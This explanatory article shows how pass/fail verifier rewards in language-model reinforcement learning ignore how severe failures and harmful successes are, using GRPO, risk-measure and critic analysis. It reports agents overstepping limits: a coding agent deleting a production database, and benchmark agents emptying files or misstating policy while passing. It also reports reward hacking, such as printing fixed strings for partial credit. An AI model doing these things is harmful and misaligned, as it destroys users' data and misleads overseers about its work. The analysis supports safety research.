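# Pass/fail rewards in language-model training and the severity of failures they leave out

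## What a pass/fail reward is and what severity means

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It makes models better at mathematics and programming, and increasingly at long jobs in which the model works as an agent, running commands, editing files and calling other software. For many of these tasks, a program checks the result and returns a score of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.

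A pass/fail reward records whether the task succeeded, but not how bad a failure was or what else happened on the way to a success. This hardly matters when a model gets a sum wrong, but it can matter a great deal when an agent has write access to a company's database, since one failed attempt may leave the data unchanged and another may delete it all. Researchers differ on how to address this. Some would train on the success rate alone and guard against damage by other means. Others would give rare bad outcomes more weight, subtract more for worse harm, or give harm a separate pass/fail signal.

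### From a prompt to a reward

A prompt is the task as the model receives it. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) uses one from AIME, an American school mathematics competition: how many pairs of whole numbers (x, y) between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0? The answer is 117.

A rollout is one complete attempt at the prompt, including any tool use. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce many different rollouts. The model, as the source of those probabilities, is called the policy.

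The verifier is the program or model that checks the output and returns pass or fail. For the AIME problem, it extracts the final number and compares it with 117. The whole attempt receives a single reward at the end. A rollout that reaches 116 because of one arithmetic error earns 0, the same reward as a page of nonsense.

The return is the total reward a rollout earns, which here is that single reward. The return distribution gives the probability of each possible return when the model attempts the prompt. With a pass/fail reward, the return is 1 with probability p, the success rate, and 0 with probability 1 − p.

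### How the reward changes the model

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce several popular training methods to one loop. Draw a prompt x and sample M rollouts from the current model. Have the verifier label them, turn each label into a weight, and then adjust the model's parameters θ:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{\eta}{M}\,\bigl(Z_1 g_1 + Z_2 g_2 + \dots + Z_M g_M\bigr)$$

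Here η is the step size, and g_i is the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the log-probability the model gives to rollout y_i. Moving the parameters along g_i makes y_i more probable. The weight Z_i, usually called the advantage, scales this move, and a negative weight reverses it, making y_i less probable. This is a policy-gradient update. In the oldest version, REINFORCE (1992), the weight is the reward, and on average the step moves the parameters towards a higher expected return.

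The verifier's judgment enters the formula only through Z_i, so if two rollouts have the same label, the update does not reflect any difference in the harm they did.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a popular way of setting the weights. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a cheaper alternative to an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second network of about the model's own size to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO drops the second network and compares each rollout with other attempts at the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

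$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 12 of the 16 rollouts in a group pass, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each failure about −1.73. If only 2 of the 16 pass, each pass gets about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so a success weighs more when it is rare. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes no signal.

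All the failures in a group get the same number. Giving a destructive failure a reward far below 0 would change that, though dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect of a large penalty harder to predict than it looks. GRPO's full objective also limits how much weight a single update can give to a change in a rollout's probability, and DeepSeek's version penalizes drift from a reference model, but neither term depends on how harmful a failure is.

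*AgentMath* (2025) applies the same formula to the whole trajectory of an agent that solves mathematics problems with tools. Every token in a trajectory shares one advantage, so when a trajectory passes, a command that destroys a file gets the same positive weight as the useful work around it.

### Why pass/fail verifiers became common

GRPO can also use rewards that aren't pass/fail. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, a separate network that gives each answer a score. A year later, for reasoning tasks, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used rules instead of learned reward models. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a program could check it. For competition programming, a compiler and a set of test cases checked the code. A second reward, with equal weight, scored the format of the response.

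DeepSeek used simple rules instead of a learned reward model for two reasons. Learned reward models are prone to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to raise its score without doing the task better, and retraining them takes computing power and complicates the training process. With the simple rules, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of training, with no human labels on the reasoning steps.

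*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from such training, makes much the same case for rule-based rewards: they take little compute, return the same verdict every time, and are hard to game when the check matches the goal. Problems arise when the check and the goal differ.

A finer score can also be worse than a coarse one. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared two rule-based rewards on school mathematics. The binary reward depended on whether the response contained the reference answer, and the graded reward depended on how much the words of the two overlapped. Average accuracy was 57.2% with the binary reward and 41.7% with the graded one, below the model's 43.4% before training. Word overlap is a crude measure, so the result is weak evidence against careful grading, but it helps explain why binary rewards, which the paper calls the prevalent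 standard, looked attractive.

However, rules can check only some answers. In the exam questions that Su and colleagues examined, only 60.3% of the mathematics problems and 45.4% of the questions drawn from many subjects had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify. They therefore had a language model compare each response with an expert's reference answer. In one version the model returned 0 or 1, so the reward was still pass/fail. In another it returned a probability, which measured confidence that the answer was correct, not harm.

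Agent tasks often come with pass/fail checks too. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes how the main agent benchmarks score success. SWE-bench runs the agent's software patch against a suite of tests, and other benchmarks compare the final state of the environment with the intended one. These benchmarks are evaluations, but a developer can use the same kind of check as a verifier in training.

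In mathematics, a pass/fail reward leaves out little that matters, because wrong answers to a competition problem are all about equally harmless. Failed repairs to a live database, however, differ in how much harm they do.

### Severity and the two kinds of pooling

Severity is how much harm a rollout does, whether or not it passes the verifier. It is easy to confuse with partial credit, which measures how close an attempt came to passing. *What Broke & Why* recommends continuous rewards over binary ones as a form of partial credit, because they can give a direction for improvement and binary rewards don't. When Clay and colleagues trained models to produce a particular film quotation, they likewise tried a reward based on how many edits separated the output from the target. Scores like these help a model learn to pass, but they don't measure damage. An agent that wipes the customer table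 and then comes within one line of a working repair would deserve both high partial credit and a high severity rating.

Serious damage does happen in ordinary work. The engineer Alexey Grigorev describes a case from February 2026 in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*. He had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code remove some duplicate cloud resources, and it ran a bulk-delete command that destroyed a course platform's live database, including two and a half years of student work, and the automatic backups. The hosting provider restored the data about 24 hours later. A test that checked only whether the command completed would have passed, because it did complete.

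A pass/fail reward loses information about severity in two places. The first is among failures, where an agent that gives up and changes nothing gets the same 0 as an agent that breaks the system and deletes its records.

A pass/fail reward also hides differences among passes, since a clean success and a success with serious side effects both get 1. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states mathematically that every policy that always passes earns the maximum expected reward of 1, whichever passing outputs it produces. Plain REINFORCE therefore has no basis for selecting one such policy over another.

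Sampling more rollouts does not restore the distinctions that a pass/fail reward discards. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this with a computer vision task in which a model draws a box around an object and is scored on how much the box overlaps the correct one. Some runs used the full score as the reward, while others turned it into a pass or fail at an overlap of 0.5 or 0.75. All the methods scored about 0.78 when tested on whether boxes cleared 0.5. On stricter tests, the pass/fail runs levelled off, even with more rollouts per prompt, while the full-score runs kept improving. The two sets of runs also used different algorithms, so the reward may not account for the whole gap. The task measured quality rather than harm, but a threshold discards information about harm in the same way.

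Harmful passes are common enough to measure. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents ordinary tasks and ran two hidden tests on the result, one for the task and one for a particular harm. In one example, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run again without adding them twice. The agent prevents the duplication by emptying the source file, which the user didn't ask it to change. The result passes the task test, but the harm test detects the damage.

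Four frontier agents passed the task test on 95.1% of the 150 tasks. They passed but also did the harm on 58.2%, and passed without doing it on 37.0%. The best of the four, GPT-5.6-Sol, passed without doing the harm on 44.7%. The benchmark shows that agents with a high pass rate can still do harm often, including agents that were not used to build it. The figures do not estimate how often agents cause damage in everyday use, because Chen and colleagues reworded tasks until a weaker agent passed while doing harm, and built the benchmark from those cases. Human reviewers also rejected 4 of the 25 benchmark tasks they sampled.

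Cao and colleagues also found rule violations in many passes, though they did not select tasks for harm. They used GPT-5 to judge whether three models had followed the rules in their successful runs on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for airlines and shops. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved a violation, depending on the model and the setting. Many of these violations were false statements about company policy or made-up details, which are much less severe than deleting a database. Passes, like failures, therefore vary in whether they do harm and in how severe it is.

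### Three policies for one repair task

An invented example shows the difference between the two losses. An agent has to repair a database, and the verifier checks only that the repair runs. Policy A passes 90% of the time, and all its passes and failures are harmless. Policy B also has harmless passes 90% of the time, but 1% of its rollouts are failures that delete customer data. Policy C passes 90% of the time too, but 1% of its rollouts are passes that delete customer data.

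For comparison, a grade could give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then subtract 50 whenever the agent deletes customer data.

| Outcome | Pass/fail reward | Illustrative grade | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean pass | 1 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Pass that deletes customer data | 1 | −49 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmless failure | 0 | 0 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Failure that deletes customer data | 0 | −50 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
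| **Average pass/fail reward** | | | **0.90** | **0.90** | **0.90** |
| **Average grade** | | | **0.90** | **0.40** | **0.40** |

The pass/fail reward gives all three policies the same return distribution, 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The grades separate A from B and C, but B and C have the same average grade. For B it is 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × (−50) = 0.40, and for C it is 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−49) + 0.10 × 0 = 0.40.

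The figure of 50 reflects a value judgment that avoiding one deletion is worth giving up 50 passes. A company that holds medical records might choose a far higher number. The grade subtracts the 50 from passes as well as failures. If it subtracted the 50 only from failures, B would drop to 0.40, but C would stay at 0.90, level with A.

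## Why a pass/fail reward leaves one number per prompt

Policies A, B and C earn the same average pass/fail reward, although two of them delete customer data. A developer who worries about rare disasters can't distinguish the policies by the spread of their rewards or by the worst few per cent either, because the average of a pass/fail reward determines both.

### From verdicts to a Bernoulli distribution

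Take one prompt x and a policy π, which gives each possible rollout y a probability π(y | x). The verifier v sorts the rollouts into passes, with v(y) = 1, and failures, with v(y) = 0. The success rate is the total probability of all the passes:

$$p = \sum_{y\,:\,v(y)=1} \pi(y \mid x)$$

The return therefore has a Bernoulli distribution, like a coin that lands heads with probability p.

This sum discards the information about severity. The database repair has four outcomes (a pass or a failure, each with or without a deletion), and describing how often they occur takes three numbers, since the four probabilities must add up to 1. The verifier merges these outcomes into pass and failure, which leaves one number, the probability of a pass. The same is true for a real agent with a vast number of possible rollouts.

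The usual summaries of the return all follow from p. The mean is 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the mean of the squared return is also p, and the variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). The α-quantile, which marks off the worst fraction α of outcomes, is 0 if more than that fraction are failures and 1 if fewer are. At p = 0.9, the 5% quantile is 0 and the 20% quantile is 1. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out that with a binary reward, exceeding any threshold between 0 and 1 is the same event, a pass. The return therefore exceeds 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with the same probability, p, whereas a finer reward could give three different probabilities.

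Changing the two reward values does not add information either. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical rewards as 1 for a correct answer and either 0 or −1 for a wrong one. A developer could set the reward for failure at −100, but harmless failures would then get −100 too. Under GRPO, the change would have no effect. If 12 of 16 rollouts pass, each failure's advantage is about −1.73 whether it is scored 0 or −100.

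### Risk measures as functions of p

Researchers in finance and control theory have long used objectives that penalize risk as well as reward a high average. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) study a broad class of these objectives, called law-invariant, whose value depends only on the probability distribution of the return. They observe that when the return is either a fixed amount, with probability p, or 0, the value of any law-invariant measure is "a function of p alone". If that function never falls as p rises, the policy with the highest success rate is also the best under the risk measure.

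Latha and colleagues use this fact to prove that certain planning problems are as hard under these measures as for plain success probabilities. The same fact applies to one prompt with a pass/fail reward. The table gives the formulas for a reward of 1 or 0, with the values at p = 0.9.

| Objective | Formula | Value at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---:|
| Mean | p | 0.90 |
| Mean minus λ times variance, λ = 2 | p − λp(1 − p) | 0.72 |
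| CVaR, α = 0.20 | max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α) | 0.50 |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α) | 0.00 |
| Exponential utility, θ = −5 | (1/θ) log(1 − p + pe^θ) | 0.45 |
| pass@k, k = 4 | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 0.9999 |

Conditional value at risk (**CVaR**) is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. With a pass rate of p = 0.9 and α = 0.20, the worst fifth of outcomes contains all the failures, which are 10% of rollouts, and an equal number of passes, so the average is 0.5. In general, failures are 1 − p of all rollouts and passes fill the rest of α, so the average is (α − (1 − p))/α = 1 − (1 − p)/α. If failures fill the whole fraction, the average is 0.

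In that last case, a small improvement in p leaves CVaR at 0, so the gradient is zero. With α = 0.05, CVaR gives no training signal until the model passes more than 95% of the time.

With a pass/fail reward, the standard CVaR estimator for sampled rollouts also gives every failure in a group the same weight. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes this estimator. A rollout at or below the sample's α-quantile gets a weight proportional to its return minus that quantile, and every other rollout gets 0. In a group of 16 rollouts with α = 0.25, if 8 pass, the quantile is 0 and all 16 weights are 0. If 14 pass, the quantile is 1, so the passes get 0 and the two failures get −0.25 each, even if only one of them deleted anything.

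*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a flat stretch at the bottom of the return distribution a tail barrier, and says that any reward with discrete values is prone to it. *Return Capping* (2025) describes the earlier paper's remedy as starting with the ordinary average and slowly lowering α to its target. With a pass/fail reward, this raises the success rate throughout, with a multiplier, 1/α, that grows as α falls. CVaR is meant to direct training towards disasters, but here the worst 5% of outcomes is a portion of the failures selected without regard to how destructive they are.

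**Exponential utility**, also called entropic risk, averages e^(θR) over the returns R, takes the logarithm and divides by θ. A negative θ gives low returns more influence. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the objective moves from the minimum reward when θ is very negative, through the mean near θ = 0, to the maximum when θ is very positive. The paper uses positive values to encourage exploration. For a pass/fail (Bernoulli) return, the objective rises with the pass probability p for any θ, so negative and positive values rank all policies in the same order on a single prompt.

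The mean-minus-variance objective need not rise with p. At λ = 2 it equals 2p² − p, which falls from 0 at p = 0 to −0.125 at p = 0.25 and returns to 0 at p = 0.5. A policy that always fails scores better than one that passes a quarter of the time, because constant failure has no variance. A model that starts below 25% would learn to fail more. Latha and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the reward for a pass to a small value, 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks the variance term relative to the mean. Even without this fix, the objective is still a function of p, so the variance penalty depends on how unpredictable the outcome is and doesn't account for how harmful a failure is.

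**pass@k.** This is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts passes. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, show that on any one prompt its gradient is the gradient of p multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), which is never negative. The chain rule gives a similar result for every smooth function F of the success rate:

$$\nabla_\theta F(p) = F'(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$$

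(θ here stands for the model's parameters.) The choice of F sets the length of the step, and in cases like mean minus variance it can reverse it, but the step always lies along the same line. That line is itself blind to severity. If ḡ_pass and ḡ_fail are the average log-probability gradients over passes and over failures, then

$$\nabla_\theta p = p(1-p)\,(\bar g_{\text{pass}} - \bar g_{\text{fail}})$$

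A destructive failure contributes to ḡ_fail in proportion to how often it occurs, exactly as a harmless one does.

### Why no processing of the rewards separates A, B and C

All three policies have a success rate of 0.9, so every value in the table's last column applies to each of them. Suppose a developer samples 10,000 rollouts from each policy and keeps only the rewards. Each list will contain about 9,000 ones and 1,000 zeros. About 100 of B's zeros and about 100 of C's ones will come from rollouts that deleted customer data, but nothing in the lists marks them. The rewards are independent draws from the same Bernoulli distribution, so any calculation on them, whether or not it is in the table, has the same distribution of results for A, B and C. This is true even of training a neural network on the rewards.

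The rollouts differ, and a second check that read the commands could find the deletions. The training updates differ too, because each weight multiplies its own rollout's gradient. Training makes B's deletions less likely, because they occur in rollouts that fail, and C's more likely, because they occur in rollouts that pass.

A stricter verifier can change which attempts pass. If it also checked that the customer table still existed, C's success rate would drop to 0.89, slightly below A's. B would still tie with A, because the attempts in which it deleted the table already counted as failures.

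### The flat objective

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves that all policies that always pass tie on the objective, and the same holds for policies that share any other success rate. The paper groups all policies with the same expected reward into a slice, so A, B and C are in the 0.9 slice. Moving probability from one pass to another, or from one failure to another, keeps a policy in its slice and leaves the objective unchanged.

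Many training set-ups add a term that does distinguish policies within a slice. They subtract β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the base model, meaning the model before this stage of training. The objective then depends on more than the return distribution. If the model could represent any distribution at all, the best policy would be

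$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; a(y)\, e^{v(y)/\beta}$$

where a(y) is the base model's probability of rollout y. The verdict v(y) takes only two values, so all passes get one multiplier and all failures get another. Training moves probability from failures to passes but keeps the proportions within each group as they were in the base model.

If B and C are each used as a base model, a β of about 0.42 raises the success rate from 90% to 99%. One in ten of B's failures still deletes data, so deletions fall from 1% of rollouts to 0.1%. One in ninety of C's passes also still deletes data, but because passes are now more common, deletions rise from 1% to 1.1%. Among rollouts with the same reward, the KL term favors those the base model was already likely to produce, so it helps only to the extent that the base model already avoided deleting data.

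Real models may not reach this ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* argues that when the KL penalty is weak, a model with limited flexibility tends to concentrate on a few passing outputs. In its toy example, 9 of the 27 possible three-symbol sequences pass because their first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the one before. With β = 0.1, the trained model put 97% of its probability on a single passing sequence. None of the sequences is harmful, but if some of the nine had been, a pass/fail reward would not have steered the model toward a safe one.

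### What a critic learns from pass/fail rewards

PPO's second network, called a critic, estimates at each point in a rollout how well the attempt will go. These estimates can change from token to token, so a critic might seem able to recover information that a single final reward leaves out.

Pass/fail rewards can be used to find where an attempt went wrong. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that with a pass/fail reward at the end and no discounting, the true value of a partial output is the probability that its continuation will pass. In one example, a model solving an equation moved from a correct step to the false claim that the only solution was x = 0. Sampling many continuations before and after the claim gave an estimated drop of 0.992 in the chance of success, while the ordinary PPO critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Across training, such critics got the direction of change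 right only about half the time.

Wang and colleagues' improved critic tracks these changes somewhat better, but it still tracks a probability of passing. Predicting the whole distribution of future rewards would add nothing because, as *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes, that distribution is also Bernoulli at every partial output.

A perfect critic can pinpoint the command that changes the chance of passing, but its advantages don't measure the harm that command does. Suppose that whenever B or C deletes customer data, it does so in its first command, and that the value before that command is 0.9. All of B's deletions end in failure, so the value drops to 0 and the command gets an advantage of −0.9. Giving up harmlessly at the same point would get the same advantage. All of C's deletions end in a pass, so the value rises to 1, the command gets an advantage of +0.1, and the update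 makes the deletion more likely.

### Where the reduction stops

The result holds for one prompt, two possible returns and an objective that depends only on the return distribution. Training often departs from these conditions, but few of the common departures restore information about severity.

Success rates vary from prompt to prompt, so objectives that agree on every single prompt can disagree about the average. With k = 4, the multiplier in the pass@k gradient is about 2.9 for a prompt with a 10% success rate and 0.004 for one with a 90% success rate. All prompts share the same model parameters, so an update that helps on a hard prompt may hurt on others. Barakat and colleagues prove that a step that raises average pass@k can lower the average success rate. The choice of objective therefore affects which prompts training emphasizes. A developer could use this to give risky prompts more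 weight, but every failure on a risky prompt would get the same extra weight, including the harmless ones.

**Noisy verifiers.** A verifier that makes mistakes still returns 0 or 1, so the return is still Bernoulli, with a different success rate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, write ρ⁺ for the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong output and ρ⁻ for the chance that it rejects a right one. If errors depend only on whether the output is right, the observed success rate is

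$$\tilde p = \rho^{+} + (1 - \rho^{+} - \rho^{-})\,p$$

In one cited set of results on mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. At those rates, a policy with a true success rate of 90% would appear to pass about 81% of the time with the rule-based checker and about 79% with the language model.

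The bracketed factor measures how well the verifier distinguishes correct responses from incorrect ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that noise mostly slows learning if the factor is positive, and that more training cannot help if the factor is zero or negative.

Errors that depend on a feature of the output are more dangerous, because the model can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment in which the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The trained model's true success rate was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the verifier was clean. The observed return was still Bernoulli, but its success rate was no longer a good estimate of the true one.

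**Length, steps and discounting.** Some developers reward brevity as well as correctness. *DLER* (2025) gives the general form as a correctness reward plus a length term, which can produce many different returns. The simplest version gives 0 to any response over a length limit, so the return stays binary but a correct response must also be short enough to pass. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adjusts a binary reward to favour early solutions, so the return depends on the step at which the model first reaches a correct solution.

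Discounting has a similar effect. It multiplies a reward that arrives at step T by γ^(T−1), where γ is at most 1. At γ = 0.999, a pass is worth about 0.91 after 100 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that discounted models gave shorter answers and matched the accuracy of undiscounted ones on average, though heavier discounting could reduce accuracy. Nearly all training frameworks for language models use γ = 1, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), so discounting usually doesn't prevent the reduction to one number per prompt.

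Discounting gives passes of different lengths different returns, but a failure still earns 0 however much damage it does. Part of the CVaR result also still holds. Latha and colleagues show that, with or without discounting, when returns cannot be negative, CVaR is above 0 only if the chance of a positive return exceeds 1 − α.

A reward that gives partial credit separates failures. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the usual binary reward for programming tasks with the share of tests a program passed, in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. With K tests, the pass-rate reward can take K + 1 values, and describing its distribution takes up to K numbers instead of one. In groups of rollouts whose rewards were not all equal, 47.2% of the samples got a reward strictly between 0 and 1.

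Giving partial credit did not reliably make models better at programming. In Li and colleagues' main comparison, the success rate on new problems was 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% with the binary reward. With another model, it was 44.2% with partial credit and 46.4% with the binary reward. They found that the share of tests passed was a poor measure of how close a program was to being fully correct, since a crude shortcut could pass many tests and a nearly correct program could fail most of them.

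Partial credit can be worse than no information as a measure of harm, because a harmful program can score higher than a harmless one. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) scores programs in stages: 0 for a syntax error, 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing some output, and more for passing tests. A program that deleted a directory, printed a message and failed every test would score 0.6, while one with a syntax error would score 0, even though it cannot run and so cannot delete anything.

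## The case for training on the success rate alone

A developer can accept that a pass/fail reward captures only the success rate p and still see no reason to add anything to it. On this view, the common algorithms already raise p, a model that always passes has no bad failures, and a simple check is harder to cheat than a detailed score. Restricted permissions and backups can limit the damage from any remaining failures.

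### What the common algorithms optimize

Davis and Recht show that several algorithms with different formulas each maximize an increasing function of the success rate, p. REINFORCE maximizes p itself. Rejection sampling, which discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the passes, maximizes a function close to log p, and GRPO maximizes one close to arcsin √p.

The GRPO result takes only a few lines if the group is so large that its mean and standard deviation equal the true values, p and √(p(1 − p)). A pass then gets the advantage (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), and a failure gets −p/√(p(1 − p)). Passes make up a fraction p of the rollouts and failures the other 1 − p, so the average update is

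$$p\cdot\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\bar g_{\text{pass}}-(1-p)\cdot\frac{p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\bar g_{\text{fail}}=\frac{p(1-p)\,(\bar g_{\text{pass}}-\bar g_{\text{fail}})}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Gradient ascent on h(p) gives the update h′(p)∇p. For GRPO, h′(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)), so h(p) = 2 arcsin √p up to an additive constant. The factor of 2 only changes the step size.

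The derivative h′(p) is the weight that an algorithm puts on improving a prompt whose success rate is p.

| Algorithm | h(p) | h′(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling (approximately) | log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO (large groups) | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |

With very large groups, GRPO's weight is five times as large at a success rate of p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. With a more realistic 16 rollouts per group, Davis and Recht's formula gives a smaller rise, from about 1.9 to 3.7, because at p = 0.99 about 85% of groups contain no failure and produce no update. The extra weight is the same whether the remaining 1% of rollouts fail harmlessly or destructively.

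Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other h to the success rate p itself. Even with many prompts, a sufficiently flexible model would reach the same optimum under any increasing h, where it passes on every prompt, though the choice of h may affect how training gets there.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a case for log p. Supervised training usually maximizes the log-probability of the right answer, and log p is the log-probability of a pass. Its gradient is a sum of pass@k gradients:

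$$\nabla_\theta \log p = \nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}2 + \tfrac{1}{3}\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}3 + \dots$$

REINFORCE keeps only the first term of the sum. The paper's basic estimator adds up the gradients of the passing rollouts and divides by the number of passes instead of the number of rollouts. With N rollouts, this gives the first N terms on average.

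The change made a large difference in some tests. On computer-generated mazes, models trained with the new method and 16 rollouts per maze did better than models trained with GRPO and 128. On four mathematics benchmarks, models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained with the new method matched or beat those trained with GRPO. These gains came from changing h and keeping the pass/fail reward, which supports the view that developers can improve training without grading failures. The method does not extend directly to graded rewards.

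Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that GRPO still raises the success rate when training includes a KL penalty, in a simplified version without limits on the size of each update. If each round of training finds the best policy for that round's objective, the success rate follows

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{1+\dfrac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{p_{\text{ref}}}\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\right)}$$

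where p_ref is the starting model's success rate and β is the strength of the penalty. (The full formula has a small constant under the square root.) The exponential is always below 1, so any success rate at which the process settles is above p_ref. It need not be 1, however. Starting from 50%, the formula settles at about 60% with β = 5 and at nearly 100% with β = 1.

In Mroueh's experiment, GRPO raised a small model's success rate on school mathematics problems from 21% to 37.5%. The rate hardly rose on problems that the original model never solved, as the formula predicts.

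### Whether pass/fail checks are harder to exploit

A graded score gives the model more ways to earn reward without doing the task. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* warns that the model can exploit every component a developer adds to a reward.

In an example from *Agnostics* (2025), a model learning to program in Lua earned 1 for passing all the tests and 0.2 for a program that ran without an error but gave the wrong output. The model often announced a "draft" and submitted a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". During training, the average partial reward rose faster than the average full reward, and the trained models solved fewer problems than a comparison model.

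Training for factual accuracy is a less artificial example. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a response a reward of 1 if it contradicted none of the documents retrieved to check it, and 0 otherwise. They compared this with a continuous score based on checking each claim separately. In long answers, 45.8% of claims were false after training with the binary reward and 51.7% after training with the continuous one. Scores on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, fell by 1.4% with the binary reward and 22.8% with the continuous one. Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that a continuous score can reward changes of style that leave the facts unchanged. The two rewards also used different checking procedures, so the difference in results may not be due entirely to the number of reward levels.

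*Echo-N1* (2025) found a similar advantage in training for empathetic conversation, where no program can check the answer. A learned reward model estimated the probability that a response was better than a reference response. Converting that probability into a discrete verdict worked better than using it directly, and it delayed reward hacking.

But the less complete a pass/fail check is, the easier it is to exploit. In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model had to produce a 12-digit answer, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, so answers that were right only at the end got the same reward as correct ones. *What Broke & Why* accepts binary rewards where the task is truly pass/fail and the model sometimes succeeds, but prefers a graded score when the score measures the goal itself, as box overlap does in object detection. It objects to graded proxies that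 a model can raise without getting better at the task.

This argument still allows for grading harm, as long as the grade measures actual damage. It is harder for an agent to fake a count of deleted records than to seem careful to a judge.

### Tests of graded rewards

Graded rewards have often failed to make models more accurate. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool and a Python interpreter. One version earned 1 for an exact match with the reference answer and 0 otherwise, while the other earned a graded score for word overlap with the reference. Across five benchmarks, the average score was 48.2 with the graded reward and 48.0 with the binary one.

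The average combines gains on some tasks with losses on others. Grading raised the score on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require two searches, from 40.4 to 41.6, and on the harder MuSiQue from 21.1 to 22.9. It lowered the scores on school arithmetic and financial tables. A nearly complete name is often close to the right answer, but a number with one wrong digit can be useless even when most of its text matches the right answer.

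Li and colleagues found no reliable gain from rewarding programs for the share of tests they passed, and they traced the problem to the direction of the updates. They took 392 programming problems on which no sampled program passed every test, and had a language model judge whether each failed program was a few fixes from correct or took a fundamentally wrong approach. In 57.4% of the problems, the graded reward made at least one fundamentally wrong program more likely and at least one nearly correct program less likely. In one case, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, so it outscored a flawed program that was closer to a correct solution.

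Scoring the steps of a rollout can also take more compute than it is worth. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) paused each rollout at several points, sampled continuations, and credited each stretch with the change in the estimated chance of success. After the same number of updates, this method scored 1.5 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO. But the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, and when both methods could generate the same number of tokens, it finished 14.3 points behind. None of the four variants they tested beat ordinary GRPO, even when given the same training time.

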